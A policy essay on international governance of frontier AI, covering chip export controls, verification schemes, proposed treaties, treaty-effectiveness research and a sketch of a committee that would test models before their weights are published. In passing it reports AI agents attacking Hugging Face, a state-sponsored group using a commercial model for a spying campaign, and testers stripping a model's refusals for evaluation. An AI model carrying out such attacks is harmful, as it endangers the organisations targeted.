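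A limit on the most dangerous models would leave most of this business alone, but the best models attract the most users, so even a narrow limit would be expensive for China. Beijing would want something in return, such as better access to chips, and negotiators could discuss such a trade if Washington were willing to include chips in the talks. China also has its own reasons to be careful, since criminals can use a Chinese model to attack Chinese banks. In the autumn of 2026, it proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

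Poorer states object that restrictions would keep them dependent. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries, with 49 regions in China and the United States combined and 52 in the rest of the world. A country without the chips to train a model can still download one and adapt it to its languages and laws. If it loses that option, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unaudited providers, leaving governments less able to see what is happening and not much safer. Fudan University similarly complains that Washington seems to be moving towards a global chip licensing system in which a country's ability to train its own frontier model may depend on the White House.

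This is a good argument against broad restrictions, but a weaker one against limiting a few models, because a health ministry or a school can meet most of its needs without the newest one. Gomes himself cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. His evidence of displacement is also mixed. The smuggling case fits well, but he also relies on a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees used forbidden AI tools, which is weak evidence of how states would react if they couldn't get a model.

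This objection is politically powerful in the UN forums because most members want more AI and could outvote any proposal to restrict it. Supporters of limits would have to offer access as part of the same agreement, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power, and they would have to make the offer believable. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Even allies worried that Washington might cut them off, and Europe built its own system, Galileo. After June 2026, a statement alone would not make a promise of access to American models believable.

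Defenders need capable models too. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that only attackers had known about, and programmers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Hugging Face relied partly on an open-weight Chinese model when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A state is worse off when only its enemies have frontier models than when its own defenders have them too. The June order cut off American and allied defenders along with everyone else.

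Giving defenders early access would answer much of this objection. If hospitals, banks and software companies can use a model for several months before its weights are public, they can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find first. Publishing the weights immediately gives both sides the same tool at the same time, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. But small organisations with old systems may not be able to use the extra months, and someone has to decide which foreign defenders to trust. BIS made that decision alone in June, without published criteria. A standing dialogue among allies could agree on a list of trusted defenders in advance, so that a sudden restriction would harm them much less.

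### Agreements that would bind

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use access to chips to persuade states to regulate AI. An international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, and member states would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met them. He models it on the clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. Chips suit the purpose because they are hard to stockpile: a country that lost access would keep its old chips, but newer generations would soon overtake them.

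He would build up the verification in four phases:

- Each advanced chip gets a unique number, and a registry tracks its owners. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
- Every transfer leaves a record, so that if a chip disappears, its last registered holder is responsible. Inspectors check chips at random.
- New chips carry security features, such as a way to confirm their location.
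- Members withhold chips from states that do not meet the agency's standards.

Random checks can be effective. If 1% of registered chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 0.1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%. Inspectors can therefore catch the theft of a large cluster much more easily than a small leak.

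Location checks rely on the speed of signals. An inspector's computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply proves less, since the chip could be far away or the connection could be bad.

Belfield acknowledges that his agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival chip industries. It would also divide the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not, which is an old complaint about the nuclear treaty. He expects China to see the agreement as hostile, but argues that it would at least offer China a way out of the present controls if inspectors could confirm China's safeguards. The most serious gap is published weights. Members could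 regulate their own developers, but if China stayed out of the agreement, its companies could keep publishing models, and a country that failed every standard could download them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, depends on two rivals, the United States and China, jointly leading a coalition to stop the development of more capable general AI everywhere, possibly for decades. States could keep using existing models. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

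To check this, members would have to find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored chips, to check that owners were running approved models and not training new ones. Members would also interview researchers, because the agreement would restrict research too.

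Scher and his colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but better methods would undo the limit on computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years and would escape monitoring altogether. Checking whether people are secretly working on new methods is much harder than counting chips, and the research ban is the least convincing part of the plan.

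Under the agreement, the United States would lose its lead, China would lose the chance to overtake it, and each would let the other's inspectors see inside its most valuable data centres. The coalition could impose sanctions on states that refused to comply and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Scher and his colleagues accept that no government has the political will for such an agreement today. They think it would be worth these sacrifices even if the chance of human extinction from AI were only 10%. A government that considers the danger much smaller, or thinks it can keep its own AI under control, has no reason to sign.

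Any such agreement would also have to say when it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that the others could respond before it gained an advantage. The fastest builders have needed roughly that long to complete a frontier data centre.

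### Do talks lead there?

Talks help prepare for a binding agreement if they produce things it would need, such as a common test, an estimate of how many chips each side has, or a trial inspection. The talks between the United States and China have produced very little of this. An inspector could not use an agreed definition of an incident to work out which models or chips to look for. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent hoped for in November would be more useful, since any limit on publishing model weights would need tests that both governments accept.

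Scher and his colleagues would begin with confidence-building and transparency, then move on to restrictions as political will grew. Nuclear history partly supports this approach. The Geneva experts of 1958 helped prepare a treaty, but the committee on nuclear exports began only after a treaty had created the duty it had to define. A committee on AI chips or model weights might likewise achieve more once governments have agreed to control something than while they are still discussing whether to.

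Talks have not replaced controls so far. The Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI talks, wrote the November rule with the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such an arrangement before. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents.

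The talks and the controls run in parallel, and neither government has publicly offered to trade one for the other. A binding agreement on chips would need such a trade. Washington would sell chips to China if it passed inspections, and Beijing would let the inspectors in. Chip suppliers and the countries that host data centres could agree on common lists and customer checks much sooner, because they can do so without China. They cannot settle the question of published weights without China, because only Beijing can tell Moonshot or Z.ai to delay a release. Beijing has little reason to do so while the talks leave out the chips it wants in return.

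## How can committees and dialogues do harm, and which designs guard against it?

A dialogue that leaves out chips and published weights can still look like progress, and ministers who can point to it may feel less pressure to do something harder. Meetings can also spread know-how, reassure a government that ought to worry, or give a state or company respectability it has not earned.

### Talks that stand in for action

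Negotiations take up officials' limited time and give governments a respectable reason to put off a law or a licence rule. Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, warns that work on treaties may draw attention away from more important initiatives. A state that prefers the status quo can also prolong talks on purpose, as campaigners suspect some have done over autonomous weapons.

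Trade talks have held back American controls at least once. Under a November 2025 truce with China, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In exchange, China suspended some of its controls on rare-earth minerals. But the AI talks are now part of the same consultations, and negotiators may hesitate to risk them over a new control.

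Delay is especially harmful if governments lose options while they talk. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Four are reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections and the political influence of AI companies. Diplomacy works mainly on the reversible obstacles, and the nearly irreversible ones can grow while talks continue.

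Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If governments took two years to agree on a limit for training runs, the limit could be badly out of date before it took effect. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the trained model, and a developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Nobody knows how far chips can spread before governments permanently lose control, so governments may recognise that point only after passing it.

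Barnett nevertheless recommends diplomacy, including exchanges about the location of large data centres and the abilities of unreleased models. He wants governments to track chips and require reports from developers at the same time, so his argument is only against waiting for talks to finish before acting. The US government's November 2026 rule on rented chips shows that a government can hold talks and act in the same month.

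### Knowledge that leaks

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide for organisers, describes how a conversation about safety can spread the means to build stronger models, because researchers may be unable to discuss how a model fails without explaining how it works. Guest, Aird and Heide judge the added risk small, since researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it, and those who want to keep it secret will be careful in front of rivals. That reasoning fits private experts better than officials, because a government dialogue may involve unpublished material, such as an AI agent's logs or test results from unreleased models.

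A participant can also give away how capable a country's AI is without explaining how to build it. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of a company that has begun to test its models for a particular danger. If someone mentions the tests, others may conclude that the models are now capable enough to pose that danger. A rival that learns of a weakness, such as unreliable AI in a power grid, knows what to attack. It is unclear whether such disclosures also make countries race harder. The paper compares two mathematical models of AI races. In one, more disclosure increases the danger, while in the other it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

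Organisers can reduce leaks by choosing topics carefully. Guest and Williams see little risk in comparing national regulations, discussing published research on accidents, or working out when scientists should withhold a paper. They would be more careful with unreleased models and with details of how companies protect their model weights. They expect talks about keeping dangerous AI from third countries to reduce its spread overall, even if a little knowledge passes between the United States and China. But discussions often need unpublished evidence to be worthwhile. Guest and colleagues also suggest excluding researchers from the frontier companies, but organisers who do this lose the people who know most.

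Even a discussion without technical detail can backfire. To explain why AI might cause a catastrophe, a speaker has to explain how powerful it could become, and listeners may decide that their own country needs it first. Guest and colleagues support this only with anecdotes from their own experience. They advise organisers to spend little time on military uses, which may suit private experts, but officials who want to prevent an accident between armed forces cannot follow that advice. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that joint research could give a hostile participant opportunities to do harm.

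Sceptics point to Atoms for Peace, the nuclear cooperation that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Some of the technology and trained people it supplied ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of their paper, but the history is sound. The comparison is weaker because Atoms for Peace existed to transfer technology, so it fits China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization better than a committee that only tests models.

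### False reassurance

In the two-state game, a state does worst when it is the only one to withhold, and a false promise from the other state can lead it to do so. Dodge and Hochberg expect this from an AI agreement with China. In their view, American courts would hold American companies to the rules while the Chinese Communist Party let its own companies ignore them. They also argue that China would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down, because it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and did not punish.

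Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe similar cheating under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about. Downs and colleagues also count two American aircraft carriers as violations, because they weighed close to 36,000 tons and the limit was 33,000. This is hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that American institutions rule out cheating.

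The danger is greatest where one side gives something up in exchange for a promise. The current talks between Washington and Beijing set no limits that either side could cheat on, and a country does not have to disarm to receive a warning about a runaway agent. Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot count copies of a model. But large data centres are easier to inspect, and Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

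Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips and move as fast as possible. Their own examples of smuggling and rented computing show that this policy is hard to enforce, and it would not help either government tell an accident from an attack.

Even if no one signs a promise, a committee can create false confidence by relying on what governments report about themselves. According to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, critics routinely question countries' assessments of their own pandemic preparedness because governments can manipulate them, and the outside evaluations meant to correct this are voluntary and limited in use. A committee on AI should therefore list what it could not check as prominently as what it found.

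### Propaganda and friendlier forums

A government can use a forum to look responsible without behaving responsibly. Dodge and Hochberg see China's proposed organisation as a chance for Beijing to pose as the architect of AI governance. They contrast the proposal with Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model to carry out 80% to 90% of a spying campaign against about 30 targets.

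Research on human rights offers some support for the general worry. Poirier and Hoffman report that, of the treaties studied, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences afterwards, though the studies did not test this explanation.

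Private meetings give participants less opportunity to perform for an audience, which helped the American and Soviet navies, but they also make it harder to hold anyone to account. The organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines for genetic engineering, thought that inviting journalists had made the results more legitimate. Secrecy can also make people suspect that participants are serving a foreign power. Guest and colleagues note that the Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism. Taking money from neutral foundations and inviting participants with varied views of the other country would help to avoid such suspicion.

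States can also move a subject to whichever forum suits them. In the 1980s the United States and its allies moved intellectual property from a specialised UN agency into trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter rules. They got a binding agreement in 1994. So forum shopping can strengthen or weaken rules, depending on what the state that moves the subject wants. With AI, the more likely danger is that a government with a popular open-weight industry will favour the body with the easiest test. Governments could guard against this by agreeing to use the same tests in every forum, but a mistake in those tests would then affect all of them.

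### Capture by companies

A committee that needs companies' data and experts may come to see AI as the companies do. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, because their leaders believe in the technology and stand to gain from it. He cites a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. It can also be hard to separate expertise from commercial interest. Several members of the American AI commission, for example, ran companies that sold computing to the government.

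Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests, and *Complex Interventions for a Complex System?* reports proposals for equivalent rules on other unhealthy products. AI regulators cannot copy the rule completely, because outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets them, whereas doctors can measure the harm of smoking without a tobacco company's help. A workable version would let company staff give evidence and correct technical errors, but not vote or draft conclusions. Excluding them from voting and drafting might lead the committee to recommend measures that engineers know to be impractical.

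### What research says about treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies of treaties and combines the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the effects governments intended. Outside those fields, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Larger negotiating forums also seemed to do worse, perhaps because members weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

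The researchers turned each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so that they could compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows. A high value can come from a large effect or just from a lot of data, so the averages are a poor measure of how much a treaty achieved. Poirier and Hoffman, who worked on the study, acknowledge that many treaties outside trade may simply lack rigorous research. States that accept penalties may also be the ones that already intended to comply.

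Another advantage of trade rules is that a country harmed by a breach has its own reason to bring a claim. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* attributes this to the exchange of concessions among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Chip sales work in a similar way, since a supplier can stop selling to a buyer who breaks the rules. Published model weights offer no similar response, because a government that answered a rival's release of a dangerous model by releasing one of its own would only add to the danger.

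Downs and colleagues explain why a good record of compliance can mislead. Scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements without any threat of punishment, and concluded that enforcement matters little. But states choose which treaties to sign, and may choose those they can keep without effort. Downs and colleagues compare relying on compliance records to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

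The depth of cooperation is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish the other for cheating by raising its tariffs again. A 5% cut needs only two periods of punishment to hold. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable, so they need longer punishments, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

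The historical examples that Downs and colleagues give mostly fit their argument. The SALT II limits on American and Soviet missiles, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. When trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made it harder for a losing state to block a ruling. The START treaty is a possible exception, because it cut nuclear warheads by about 40% without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit this but note that the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, so the treaty may have required less change than it seems.

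### What carries over to bodies without binding rules

The finding on enforcement does not apply directly to a committee that only reports, because nobody can violate its mandate, but the warning about shallow promises does. If governments accept 90% of a committee's advice, the committee may have persuaded them, or it may have recommended what they already planned to do. It is similarly unclear whether the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework changed what the companies that kept it did, especially those that had published one before the summit.

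Direct evidence on voluntary rules is thinner and mostly discouraging. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* found that, four years after the adoption of this code on hiring health workers from abroad, most of the people interviewed in four rich countries knew of no significant policy change it had caused. Findings after 11 months had been similar. Earlier work that the evaluation draws on found that such agreements need incentives that match states' own interests, institutions that promote compliance, and well-funded groups that press for action.

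Treaty studies that measured effects from signing found larger ones than studies that started at later legal stages, which is a more hopeful result for dialogues. One of the researchers told Nautilus, a science magazine, that the negotiating process might matter more than enforcement years later. Public attention and contact between officials could both change behaviour, and a standing dialogue provides at least the contact. But Downs and colleagues' argument suggests another explanation, that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

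A committee without enforcement power can also rely on outside bodies that have it. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl, in *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance*, suggest using pressure from outside an agreement while states are unwilling to accept sanctions within it. For AI, a national licensing office could use a committee's findings when deciding on a chip sale, or a government could refuse to buy models that had failed the committee's tests. Publicity might also help. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for the treaty study, treats "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement alongside fines, but the published findings do not show whether shaming works on its own.

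### Design choices and their costs

A narrow mandate makes it easier to reach a conclusion and limits what can leak. Guest and colleagues observe that people who try to cover every harm from AI will only have time to treat each one superficially. But a narrow mandate also stops negotiators from trading one subject for another, such as chips for limits on published weights.

A small committee can agree faster, while a large one gives the result more legitimacy and leaves fewer states out. Guest and colleagues think that third countries can also make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. But they found that, of the ten countries that produced the most AI research, only India was neither one of those two nor a clear American ally. Choosing members by expertise alone would therefore tilt the committee against China.

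A fixed calendar keeps talks going through a crisis, when governments most need them. It also means that neither side can demand concessions for attending. Guest and Williams report that American policymakers complain of having to make such concessions to China. But governments lose an easy way to show displeasure, and may have to defend a meeting held a week after an outrage. China has often suspended the maritime talks, so scheduling meetings in advance does not guarantee that they happen.

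Permanent technical staff remember what earlier delegations learned and can work between meetings. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* lists a permanent secretariat as an advantage of treaties like the tobacco convention. But permanent staff also cost money every year, attract spies, and develop an interest in keeping their jobs.

Access to companies' data lets a committee check claims instead of repeating them. Barnett would require developers to report capabilities and incidents, protect employees who expose wrongdoing, and perhaps accept resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Each additional person who sees a secret could leak it, so the committee's staff could run tests on the developer's premises and take away only the results. They would then have to trust that the developer had shown them the right model.

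A report is easy to ignore if nobody has to reply. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, it can only recommend changes, but the law gives the transport secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing. A similar duty would force a named ministry to decide on each recommendation, but it might also lead governments to press the committee for softer findings so that they had less to answer.

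A review date stops a useless body from taking up attention for decades. But it also gives opponents a scheduled chance to close a useful one, and staff may avoid controversial findings as the date approaches.

### A committee on publishing model weights

Suppose eight states with strong AI developers, including the United States and China, create a committee on publishing model weights. Its mandate might contain either set of terms below.

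| Subject | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The committee will consider issues relating to open AI | The committee will report whether each leading model due for publication exceeds agreed limits on hacking and help with biological weapons |
| Members | Any interested state may join; members approve every sentence by consensus | Each of the eight states appoints two experts; a majority can issue a report, with dissents attached |
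| Calendar | Members will meet when they consider it useful | Members will meet every three months, whatever the state of relations |
| Staff | The host will lend officials | The committee will employ its own testers on five-year contracts |
| Data | Members encourage developers to share information | Members will require developers by law to allow testing 45 days before publication |
| Answer | Governments will take note of the report | A named ministry in the developer's country will decide within 15 days of the report and publish its reasons |
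| Review | None | The mandate will lapse after three years unless members renew it |

Under the strong mandate, a company that wanted to publish a model on 1 June would have to give the testers access to it by 17 April. The testers would remove its trained refusals, test it for 30 days and report by 17 May. The ministry could then allow publication, delay it or demand changes. Moonshot planned 11 days between opening Kimi K3 to users and publishing its weights, so the rule would add about five weeks for a similar model. Hospitals and banks could use that time to repair flaws the tests revealed.

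Under the weak mandate, the members might still be discussing their agenda on 1 June. The company could decline to share anything, and the committee could fulfil its mandate by publishing a report a year later on the benefits and risks of openness.

Under the strong mandate, governments would still make the decision. A ministry could allow the release of a dangerous model and give poor reasons, although the other members would have two weeks' warning. The committee could do nothing about a company in a non-member country. The mandate gets most of its force from the members' duty to compel their own developers, but that duty has to come from national law, and members might never accept it.

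To find out whether the committee was changing anything, each ministry could record, before seeing the test results, whether it intended to allow publication. After three years, reviewers could compare those records with the final decisions. If no finding had ever changed a ministry's mind, they would have a good reason to let the mandate lapse. But a ministry might misstate its intentions to look open-minded. The records would also miss a company that removed dangerous training data because it expected the test, so the reviewers would have to compare successive models from the same developer too.
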